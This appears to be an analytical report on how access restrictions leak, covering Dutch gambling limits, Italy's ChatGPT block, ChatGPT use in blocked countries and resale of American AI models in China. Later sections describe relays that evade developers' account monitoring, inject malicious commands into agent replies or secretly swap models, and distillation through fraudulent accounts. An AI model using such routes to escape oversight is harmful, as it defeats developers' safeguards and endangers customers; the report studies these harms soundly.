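Most of that money stayed in the licensed market. Total licensed revenue was only 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024. For every €100 that operators had earned before, €74 came from the heaviest-losing accounts, and this later fell to about €18. Total revenue fell by only €16, so other accounts must have brought in roughly €40 more. This calculation is rough because the figures do not cover exactly the same months.

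Some of the €40 probably came from heavy gamblers who were now losing a few hundred euros in each of several accounts. The limits apply per account, and a player can have accounts with many operators. According to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), the regulator's half-yearly market report, the number of accounts in use rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million during 2025, while the number of players did not grow. The regulator suspects that some players are spreading their gambling across accounts to get around the limits.

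The rules therefore look more effective when losses are measured per account than per player. The average monthly loss per account fell 37%, from €116 in the eight months before the rules to €73 in the second half of 2025. The average loss per player fell 23%, from €160 in the first half of 2024 to €124. AI companies that limit each account would have the same difficulty judging the effect of their limits.

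### Channelisation by players and by spending

Anyone who gambles on an illegal site has none of these protections. The regulator's estimates of how much gambling stays with licensed operators depend greatly on what it counts, and it has revised its estimates for spending more than once.

| Period | Licensed share of players | Licensed share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (new limits from October) | – | 54% |
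| First quarter of 2025 | 93% or 96% | – |
| First half of 2025 | – | 49%, later revised to 56% |
| Second half of 2025 | 91% or 95% | 53% |
| All of 2025 | – | 59% |

Only the higher figure for players includes those who use both kinds of site. SBC News (2026), a trade publication, gives the original 49% for early 2025. The full-year figures come from the regulator's October 2026 report, as described in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026).

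An annual share cannot be higher than the shares in both halves of the year, so the regulator must have changed its estimates again between the spring and October 2026. When the first figures for early 2025 came out, Dutch News' *Illegal online gambling grows, outstrips licenced websites* reported that people were spending more on illegal sites than on legal ones, and quoted the regulator's suggestion that the new rules might explain the shift. On the latest figures, however, the licensed share of spending was five percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2024, although the limits applied for only the last three months of 2024.

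But the government's letter to parliament presenting the October report describes the overall picture as unchanged and the licensed market as stabilising (1848.nl, *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland*, 2026).

Even a perfectly accurate channelisation rate would not measure leakage. Suppose players lose €100 million a month at licensed sites and €80 million at illegal ones. New limits cut the licensed losses to €80 million, as intended, and no players move to illegal sites. The channelisation rate falls from 56% to 50%, though leakage is zero. Leakage would appear as extra losses at the illegal sites.

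### How the regulator estimates illegal gambling

The Kansspelautoriteit buys data on the number of players from the research company GfK, whose software records the websites and apps that about 6,000 Dutch people use. Only about 300 of them gamble online. The estimate for the second half of 2025 was that 480,000 people a month used only licensed sites, 30,000 only illegal ones and 20,000 both. If the panel has the same proportions, the figures for illegal gambling depend on the behaviour of around 30 people.

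Illegal operators do not report their revenue, so the regulator estimates spending from the number of Google searches for their sites. This method has the weakness described above for Google Trends, since the regulator has to assume how much money a search represents. Tampering with the searches can also distort the estimate. While preparing its spring 2026 report, the regulator found that its estimate of illegal revenue had quadrupled within a few months and then halved. Three operators accounted for the whole swing. The regulator suspected that they were inflating their search numbers and removed them from the estimate, which made it steadier but left out whatever they really earned.

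The corrected figures show illegal revenue growing gradually, in line with earlier years, which is evidence against a sudden shift to illegal sites when the limits began. The regulator had earlier reported that monthly searches for the 100 most popular illegal sites rose by 23% after October 2024, from 765,000 to 941,000, and concluded that the illegal market had grown. Some of that rise may not be real if the three suspect operators were among the 100.

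### Did the limits drive players away?

Members of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, have asked the government whether the 2024 rules directly caused the legal gambling market to stagnate and the illegal one to grow, and what evidence the regulator had given for this.

Three months after the deposit limits took effect, the Dutch gambling tax rose from 30.5% to 34.2%, and in January 2026 it rose again to 37.8%, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). Operators who pay more tax may offer worse odds or smaller bonuses, which would give even players far below the limits a reason to leave licensed sites. Licensed online gambling in the EU grew by 11% in 2025, while Dutch licensed revenue was flat from one half of the year to the next. Something specific to the Netherlands probably held revenue back, but this comparison cannot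 separate the effect of the limits from that of the tax.

A comparison like the one for the American states would be more convincing, but it isn't possible because the Netherlands introduced its rules everywhere at once. Researchers could instead compare players just above the deposit threshold with players just below it. They would need data on individuals' gambling at both licensed and illegal sites, and a panel with 300 gamblers is too small.

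A country acting alone also has difficulty enforcing its laws against the illegal sites. Driessen (2026) reports in *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken* that the regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, has called for a European approach because the operators and the infrastructure they use are international.

### Whether the heaviest gamblers leave first

There is good reason to expect this, because fewer than one player in ten deposited more than the new thresholds before the rules took effect, so most players had little reason to leave. The difference between the two channelisation rates is also consistent with it, since illegal sites have a small share of the players but nearly half of the money. The Kansspelautoriteit takes this as a sign that people who gamble illegally lose considerably more on average.

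Its figures imply that players on illegal sites lose seven to nine times as much as those on licensed sites. In the second half of 2025, licensed sites took about €100 million a month from 500,000 players, or €200 each. If that was 53% of all spending, illegal sites took about €89 million a month from 50,000 players, or nearly €1,800 each. The later estimate of 59% gives about €1,400 each. A ratio this high may mean that the panel misses many illegal gamblers, or that the search method overstates what they spend.

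The Dutch figures make it likely that heavy gamblers are over-represented on illegal sites, but they do not show how many moved there after October 2024, or whether they did so because of the limits. Some of those with higher losses on illegal sites were probably there already, which makes their gambling unreached use. Others may lose more because no one stops them, and would have lost less at a licensed casino. The American study shows that people who spend a lot of time on adult sites often get around a block, but not that they do so more than light users.

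If heavy users leave first, licensed sites can keep nearly all their customers under a rule that does little to reduce harm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 gamblers at licensed sites, 50 heavy gamblers suffer 60 of the group's 100 units of harm, or 1.2 each. A deposit limit halves the harm to heavy gamblers who stay and has no effect on the other 950. But 20 of the heavy gamblers move to illegal sites, where each suffers one and a half times as much harm as before. The licensed sites keep 98% of their customers, while total harm falls by only 6%, from 100 units to 94.

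The 30 who stay now suffer 18 units, so harm among heavy gamblers at licensed sites falls from 60 to 18, a gross reduction of 42. The 20 who left suffer 36 units elsewhere, so the net reduction is only 6. Risk-weighted leakage is 86%, even though 98% of the players remain with licensed operators. If 25 had left instead of 20, the net reduction would be zero, and the channelisation rate by players would still be 97.5%.

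The heaviest users of an AI model are often not the dangerous ones. A software company may send millions of harmless requests, while a criminal needs only a few. The counterpart of the heavy gambler is therefore the user who does the most harm per request, and that user leaving regulated providers would barely change the number of requests they receive.

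## ChatGPT in places where it was blocked

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company did not offer it in China, Russia or Iran, and closed the service in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023. Researchers have used both cases to study what people do when they cannot lawfully use an AI model. ChatGPT had few rivals at the time, so most people who wanted a chatbot had to get around the block or do without. In 2026 people could choose among many other models, so these early cases are a better guide to how people get around a block than to how they switch to another model.

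### The Italian order

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy until it complied with privacy law. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a data breach ten days earlier had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. According to Pollicino and De Gregorio's *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the authority also objected that OpenAI told people too little about the data it collected and did not check users' ages. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

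The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. The conditions included a notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age gate. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

Several of these conditions protected only people who connected from Italy. Someone who started using a VPN during the block and left it on afterward would have appeared to be in another country and could have missed the age gate.

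The order also had effects abroad. According to DW, the Garante said that ChatGPT had returned with more transparency and rights for European users. If this reduced harm in other countries, it was negative leakage. A leakage rate measured over the four weeks of the block would not include that effect, or any benefit to Italians who later used the changed service.

### A 50% fall in output

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which appeared while the block was still in force, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. This is the best-known result about the block. It is based on hourly activity from more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and uses the same kind of comparison as the study of the American age-check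 laws.

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user published a release, a version of a program that is ready for others to install, on a given day. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% did so on an average day, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points, which is the 50% fall. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 90% for the fall. Three broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

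The headline result disappeared when Kreitmeir and Raschky revised their work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced their first paper, studied more than 36,000 users over four working days on each side of the block, with Spain as an additional comparison country, and found no significant change in overall output. Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or a request) on a given day, but less experienced users were roughly 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the block. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed.

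Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not easily recognise, but concede that it may simply have distracted the beginners. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the rise in activity was no longer significant on their main measure, but the rise in accepted changes was still significant.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT until four weeks after it ended. Italian developers' productivity, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed, was 6.4% lower during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

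One study found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did much worse. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture how software development works. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found a fall of 8.7% across all users in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether someone did anything of a given kind on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did. The beginner group was about half of all users in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study and a quarter in Bonabi and colleagues' study.

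The longer study is more useful for judging the whole block, if only because it covers all of it. But its estimates vary considerably from week to week. Productivity was 8% below that of the comparison countries in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Only the first difference is significant at the 5% level.

### What the recovery proves

In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky interpreted the two days of low output as time developers spent looking for a way around the block, and the recovery as a sign that they had found one. This is possible, but output would also have recovered if developers had gone back to working without ChatGPT or had switched to another tool. Some may have published on Wednesday what they had planned for Monday. The larger study found no overall fall in output, so output may not have dropped much in the first place.

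The difficulty is general. Let a be the share of developers who relied on ChatGPT before the block, k the share of them who keep using it or find an equally good substitute, and d the fall in output of a developer who loses it. The average fall across all developers, F, is then

F = a × (1 − k) × d

Bonabi and colleagues estimated F, the average loss of output across all developers, at 6.4%. Suppose that 64% of developers had relied on ChatGPT. If none of them got around the block or found a substitute, losing ChatGPT reduced their output by 10%. If half of them did, the reduction for the rest was 20%, and if four in five did, it was 50%. The GitHub data fit all three cases equally well, so they cannot show how many people kept using ChatGPT.

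Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out leakage in three ways, because it would have made their estimate of ChatGPT's value too low.

Bonabi and colleagues concluded that nobody in Italy could have switched to another chatbot, because Google's Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both were accessible during the block, but Bonabi and colleagues give launch dates for Europe. Smaller services did exist. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) lists PizzaGPT, a substitute chatbot, among the search terms that rose most in connection with ChatGPT that spring.

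The next test concerned GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool that stayed available in Italy. If developers had switched to it, productivity should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot supports. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects that used only supported languages and by 8.5% in projects that used only unsupported ones. Bonabi and colleagues regard these figures as similar and find no evidence of a switch. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction a switch would produce, so the test cannot rule out moderate substitution.

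To account for VPN use, the study covers only the first week, assuming that few people would have started using VPNs so soon. The search data make this assumption doubtful.

### Signs of circumvention

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for circumvention in Google searches and in data from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They used the other EU countries to estimate what the Italian figures would have been without the block, a technique called synthetic control. On the first working day, searches about VPNs were 52 points above this estimate, on a relative scale of 0 to 100. The gap closed over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Interest in VPNs was therefore highest at the start, in the week that Bonabi and colleagues chose as having the least circumvention.

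Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for a website to recognise, was about 9% above the estimate that week. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

Pollicino and De Gregorio mention reports that VPN downloads in Italy rose by 400%. Bolici and colleagues found that nearly half of the fastest-rising search terms were about VPNs. They also analysed 15,005 Italian posts on X, in which negative views of the block prevailed and some users helped each other get around it. People who post about ChatGPT are probably keener on it than most of its users, and those who complained about the block did not necessarily evade it.

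This evidence makes it very likely that some Italians evaded the block but, as with the adult sites, searches and downloads don't show what share did. The fall in searches after the first day is also ambiguous, because people stop searching both when they have a working VPN and when they give up.

There is some evidence that the block hurt Italian companies, which suggests that evasion was incomplete or difficult. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, studies Italian companies' share prices and argues that the block suits such a study because it surprised investors, was unrelated to economic conditions and came after ChatGPT was already in wide use. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023), the study found that the block hurt companies' productivity and affected investors' behaviour. If every company had easily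 kept its access, investors would have had little reason to react. But they may also have been reacting to the prospect of a longer block or stricter rules.

### Detecting ChatGPT in scientific papers

Italians lost a service they already had, but China, Russia and Iran had no lawful ChatGPT use to begin with, so researchers cannot compare use there before and after a block. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) instead compares countries by looking for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, the papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them.

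Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT was released and had ChatGPT polish them, using six different instructions. They then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. Four standard statistical methods each estimate the probability that ChatGPT was used on an abstract, and the classifier flags the abstract if the average is above 50%.

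The classifier was right 97% of the time on abstracts held back from training in biology and medicine (the servers bioRxiv and medRxiv), and 94% of the time on those from arXiv, where most papers are in computer science, physics and mathematics. This test was fairly easy because ChatGPT had polished the test abstracts under the same instructions as the training abstracts. A more realistic test used 70 journal papers whose authors had declared AI help with the writing and 70 older papers from the same journals. The classifier was right about 99% of the time, compared with 62% for the commercial detector GPTZero. It was also not noticeably less accurate for blocked countries, which matters because other detectors tend to mistake the writing of non-native speakers for a machine's.

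By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 12.6% of all preprints. The share was 22.3% for China and 11.1% for countries where OpenAI offered the service.

These shares include false alarms, which one can correct for. Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier flagged 2–3% of abstracts from blocked countries and 2–4% from the others. If f is the flagged share, e the false-alarm rate and s the share of polished abstracts that the classifier catches, then the true share is

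(f − e) / (s − e)

Correcting for the error rates that Bao and colleagues report gives about 21% for China and 8–10% for the countries with access, which makes the contrast slightly sharper. The absolute numbers are less certain, because AI use is harder to detect when a scientist asks for a light edit, or deletes "delve" afterwards, than it is in a test abstract. If the classifier caught only half of the real cases, the Chinese figure would be about 42%.

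Even the lower figure, a fifth of Chinese preprints, is too high to have come from lawful use alone. A great many scientists must have been getting around the restrictions, some of them through resold accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, was available only by invitation until the end of August 2023, and other large American chatbots mostly excluded the same countries as ChatGPT did.

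### The regression results

Bao and colleagues also compared the two groups of countries after adjusting for each paper's subject and the month it appeared. They ran the comparison for the whole period up to March 2024 and separately for the ten weeks before Google announced Bard, when any AI help almost certainly came from ChatGPT. The table gives the difference in flagged abstracts between blocked countries and the rest, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means more use in blocked countries.

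| Preprints compared | First ten weeks | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv, all authors in blocked countries | 0.0 (0.9) | +7.9 (0.7) |
| arXiv, all authors in blocked countries | −2.1 (1.3) | +2.2 (0.8) |
| arXiv, first author in a blocked country | −2.5 (1.1) | +2.8 (0.7) |
| arXiv, last author in a blocked country | −2.9 (1.1) | +2.8 (0.7) |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language, all servers | −0.7 (1.1) | +2.2 (0.8) |

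The whole-period results all show more ChatGPT use in countries where it was blocked. In the first ten weeks, the main arXiv comparison shows less use there, but the difference is not statistically significant. It becomes significant when each paper is assigned to a country by its first author alone or its last author alone. Bao and colleagues describe these two versions as consistent with their main results, which is true for the whole period but leaves out the early difference.

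Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier already flagged a smaller share of arXiv abstracts from blocked countries than from other countries (2.8% against 4.5%). That gap of 1.7 percentage points would account for most of an early difference of 2 to 3 points. This explanation is at least as likely as the block having worked at first, until people found ways around it.

The early bioRxiv result, a difference of exactly zero, is no more informative. The first ten weeks are the cleanest period for identifying the model, but few abstracts from any country showed signs of ChatGPT yet, because scientists had written many of those papers before it came out. The regression's baseline for authors with access was 2.6%, and false alarms accounted for about 2.0 points of that. Even a perfect block could have removed only about 0.6 points, less than the standard error.

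### Were the restrictions ineffective?

Bao and colleagues conclude that geographical restrictions have proven ineffective in science. Showing this requires an estimate of how much scientists in China would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had served them. The restrictions achieved nothing if that figure is 21% of preprints, the same as the observed share, but they cut use in half if it is 42%, even though China's use was still well above that of countries with access.

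Demand for ChatGPT might be higher in China because scientists everywhere publish in English, and ChatGPT's help with English is more useful to scientists in China than to those in the United States. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, setting blocked ones such as China against open ones such as South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked countries over the whole period.

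This is their best evidence because it makes a large effect from the restrictions unlikely, though a moderate one is still plausible. If the restrictions had halved use, scientists in the blocked countries would have to want ChatGPT more than twice as much as those in the open ones, which is hard to believe but possible. If they had cut use by a quarter, demand would have to be somewhat more than a third higher, and differences in the pressure to publish, the cost of professional editing or the general level of English could easily explain that.

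Local models make the whole-period figures harder to interpret, because those figures extend seven months past Ernie Bot's public release. The classifier is meant to detect ChatGPT's style, but it may well flag text from other models that write similarly. Some of the later Chinese use could therefore be lawful use of local models in place of ChatGPT. That possibility matters to OpenAI, which would want to know whether people were evading its block, but not to someone who wants to know whether the restrictions stopped AI-assisted writing.

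The study also covers a period of looser enforcement, before OpenAI took further steps in July 2024 against traffic from countries it does not serve.

The result can't be generalized to all uses of AI. Polishing an abstract takes minutes, and one working account could serve a whole laboratory. A company that wants AI agents to write code all day needs far more capacity and a reliable connection, so a block would probably hinder it more. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. Polishing an abstract is also harmless, so we would learn little about how much harm leaked even if the leakage rate for this use were near 100%.

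### Measuring use that people hide

Surveys are the simplest alternative to classifiers. Bao and colleagues cite one in which 31% of postdoctoral researchers said they used chatbots, and another in which 76% of academics said they used some form of generative AI. But people who break a rule by using AI have a reason to deny it, especially where the rule is stricter. A survey could therefore find less use in a blocked country even if actual use was the same as elsewhere.

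Text classifiers avoid that problem but go out of date, because newer models write differently and writers learn which words reveal AI use. Classifiers also work only where people publish what they wrote, as scientists do. Fraudsters and hackers do not publish their work with their names and countries, so there is often no comparable collection of texts for the uses that matter most to regulators.

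Download counts can also understate use. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its chatbot app over data protection concerns. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads from the country's official app stores would have fallen to zero regardless of how much people continued to use DeepSeek, so an analyst who equated downloads with use would wrongly conclude that use had stopped. This continued use is not leakage, because the suspension did not restrict it.

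A browsing panel like the one in the study of adult websites would give better evidence about ordinary users than any of these, but it would need to have had enough participants in the blocked country before the block began.

Researchers could also test whether a block had been holding back use by checking whether use jumped once access became lawful. According to Bao and colleagues, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Ukraine in February 2023, Saudi Arabia in August, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. Preprints are a poor source for this test, because nearly all of those from blocked countries come from China, Russia and Iran, where the service stayed closed.

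## The resale of American models in China

The workarounds that Chinese scientists used for ChatGPT in 2023 have since grown into a trade. In this form of circumvention, resellers hold accounts abroad and sell customers in China access to Claude and ChatGPT, often for a small fraction of the official price.

### Who forbids what

The main restriction comes from the American companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic prohibits sales in regions it does not support, including China, and that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts for using or reselling its API from such countries. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.) In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the company operates. According to Qian (2026), a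 researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, this ended the access that Chinese-backed firms had kept through foreign subsidiaries. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

Anthropic and OpenAI ban Chinese customers under their own rules, which some writers mistake for law. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), for example, attributes the ban on Claude and ChatGPT in China to the US government and treats resale as a way around export controls. The US government has applied export-control law to AI models, but for a narrower purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The companies' own bans had been in place long before then.

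A customer who breaks a company's terms risks losing their account, while a breach of export controls can lead to fines or prison. Resellers may still be breaking other laws, for instance if they use stolen payment cards.

China also requires companies that offer AI services to the public to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment, but most resellers do neither. Qian writes that small sellers usually escape punishment, but that the risk rises as the business grows. She also thinks the Chinese government has little interest in keeping Chinese developers from using American models. These resellers are therefore violating both American companies' terms and Chinese regulations, though until recently they risked little by doing so.

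### Sellers, customers and prices

Six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) puts the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands, but IANS took that figure from a Korean newspaper's account of other reporting, so it is closer to a rumour than an estimate.

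Most customers use the models for ordinary work. Qian lists professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies that use the models internally, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. They pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, the payment apps nearly everyone in China uses. Chainalysis surveyed 100 resale services and found that 40% also accepted cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

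A typical price is one yuan for tokens that officially cost one dollar. A yuan is worth about 14 cents, so the discount is around 86%, and Qian gives a range of 70–90%. Such a discount is unusual because a ban normally raises prices. Part of it comes from fraud and from the resale of flat-rate subscriptions. Sellers may also earn money by secretly delivering a cheaper model or keeping the customer's data.

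With discounts like these, the ban can't be the only reason people buy. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes some buyers who want cheap tokens, some who want to avoid regional limits and some who collect training data. Similar services also sell to people in the United States, who could buy from Anthropic directly. Some of the Chinese trade would therefore exist without any ban, and that part is not leakage.

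Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise in the days after an American company releases a new model. Customers may want the best model available and be unwilling to settle for a domestic one, but Chainalysis says its data cannot confirm the cause.

### Team Cymru's scan

The best public evidence on the size of the market comes from Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic. It looked for relays, which are servers that collect requests from many customers and pass them on under the reseller's accounts. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026) reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the total later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

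The researchers then examined one cluster on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there. Over eight days in late August 2026, they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4.

Team Cymru could not read the prompts or the replies, so it does not know what the customers were doing. Markovic notes that so much uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, which is one sign of a company harvesting answers to train its own model. But ordinary programming would produce similar traffic. Each time a coding assistant asks the model for a change, it sends large parts of the project and the conversation so far, and the change may be only a few lines. Someone who wanted training data would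 want long answers, so 58 bytes sent for every byte received is, if anything, weak evidence for programming.

The 81 gigabytes also equal only about 0.6% of what the customers uploaded to the cluster. The rest may have gone through further intermediaries or to other companies' models, and some may have been unrelated to Claude.

### Why 80,000 relays is not a leakage rate

The cluster is not a reliable basis for estimating the total number of customers. It had about 13 customer addresses per relay, and 80,000 relays at that rate would have just over a million, but the cluster was not chosen to be typical. The number of addresses also differs from the number of people, since a whole office can share one address and one person can use several in a week. Some relays are private servers that developers set up for themselves because they don't trust resellers with their data. Others may be idle,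 and a customer of one relay may be passed along to a second and counted twice. The increase from 10,867 relays to more than 80,000 also doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold, since researchers who keep searching find more relays that already existed.

Even an exact count of users would not give a leakage rate. The rate also depends on how much Chinese customers would have used the American models if the companies had served them, and on how much resale would have happened anyway because of the discounts. Suppose resellers handle 100 units of use, and that without the ban they would have handled 30 and lawful customers would have used 140. The ban then caused 70 units of resale and removed 140 units of lawful use, a leakage rate of 50%. If lawful demand would have been only 70 units, perhaps because official prices are high, the rate is 100%, and the 80,000 relays are consistent with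 either rate.

Qian points out that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026 and hints that Chinese users account for some of it. She may well be right, but Singapore is also rich and has many technology firms, and the companies' own usage figures by country cannot separate the two explanations.

### What the developer no longer sees

When Anthropic sells to a customer directly, it can monitor the customer's account. It can notice when a series of requests that each look innocent adds up to something dangerous, and it can close the account. A relay may send dozens of customers' requests through one account, or spread one customer's requests over many accounts. Qian gives the example of Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations. Clio once uncovered a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.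 When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, the reseller can have a replacement running within hours, so its customers may not notice.

The developer's filters still apply to resold requests, so how much danger the loss of oversight adds depends on how much harm that oversight used to prevent. Let m be the share of expected harm that watching accounts prevents, over and above what the filters stop. For the same user with the same model, relative harm is then

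1 / (1 − m)

If watching accounts prevents a tenth of the remaining harm, resale raises harm per request by 11%, and if it prevents a third, by 50%. Only the companies could estimate m, and even they would find it hard because they would have to know what banned users went on to do.

Qian warns that a terrorist could use the same route as a programmer in Shanghai, though she cites no case of this. Attackers matter most here because they value the anonymity itself, whereas the programmer only needs it to get access. An attacker in a country where Claude is on sale could also buy from a Chinese reseller. A market that grew up around a regional ban would then weaken safeguards in countries the ban doesn't cover.

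### What the intermediary sees

Resellers gain the oversight that the developer loses, since they can store every prompt and reply. When a company uses a coding assistant, these records include its source code. Chinese developers say that some resellers make their real profit by selling the records, but Qian could not verify this. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin do circulate on Hugging Face. Qian also relays warnings that customers' data could be used for fraud and blackmail.

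A relay can both read and alter what it passes on. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such intermediaries, not all of them aimed at China. Nine (about 2%) inserted malicious commands into replies, and 18 (about 4%) misused passwords or keys that passed through them. The danger is greatest for people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer without asking first.

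These harms fall on the customers, most of whom would never have faced them if they had bought directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. They should be counted in h, the harm per unit at the destination, even though a safety team that considers only misuse of its own model would leave them out.

### Which model the customer gets

Zhang and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in China and other places where access is restricted. The researchers tested three services in depth, comparing eight models at each with the official versions. They used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and matches the style of its answers against a library of known models. This method gave the wrong verdict 4% of the time on endpoints the researchers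 had built themselves.

Eleven of the 24 services' models failed the test. Four gave answers like those of a small, cheap model from another company, including two that were sold as GPT-5 but resembled GLM-4, a Chinese model. Three more resembled an older or weaker model from the right company. The remaining four most closely matched a newer or larger model from the right company, which would be an unusual way to defraud customers and may be an error in the test or in the reseller's settings. Seven of 24 (29%) is therefore a better figure for suspected fraud than the 46% in the paper's summary.

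In the most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Qian presents this as model swapping, but the fingerprint test identified the resold model as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The three resellers also failed in nearly the same way, each agreeing with the official service's answers on just under 50% of questions. A shared supplier, or a setting that cuts the model's reasoning short, would explain these results at least as well as three separate swaps.

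A newer audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked each relay factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten relays with discounts gave answers that differed from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result had changed for seven of 35 combinations of relay and model, so a single check does not guarantee what a customer will get later. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The researchers could confirm that one of these relays charged for the extra tokens.

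The test can't identify which model a relay used. Wu and colleagues also worked from the United States and chose services with English websites that took credit cards or PayPal. Their results therefore do not describe the Chinese market, where quality could be better or worse.

Some of the apparent circumvention in estimates of leakage is therefore substitution of another model without the customer's knowledge. When a reseller sends a request for Claude to a small Chinese model instead, an attacker gets less help than he paid for, but the request also avoids Anthropic's filters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers obtained through resellers were sometimes less harmful than official ones and sometimes more harmful. Under one type of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 through the resellers and 0.90 officially, on a scale where higher means more harmful. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored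 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 officially.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a cheaper model to reproduce them. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the American developers prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models.

According to Just Security, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, in February 2026 of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. This is partly why a company that examines accounts one at a time might miss the operation.

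The White House made a similar accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that copying lets foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He meant guardrails that keep answers politically neutral, while Anthropic's warning was about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Copying could remove either kind, because a model trained on good answers to programming questions learns to program but has few refusals to learn from.

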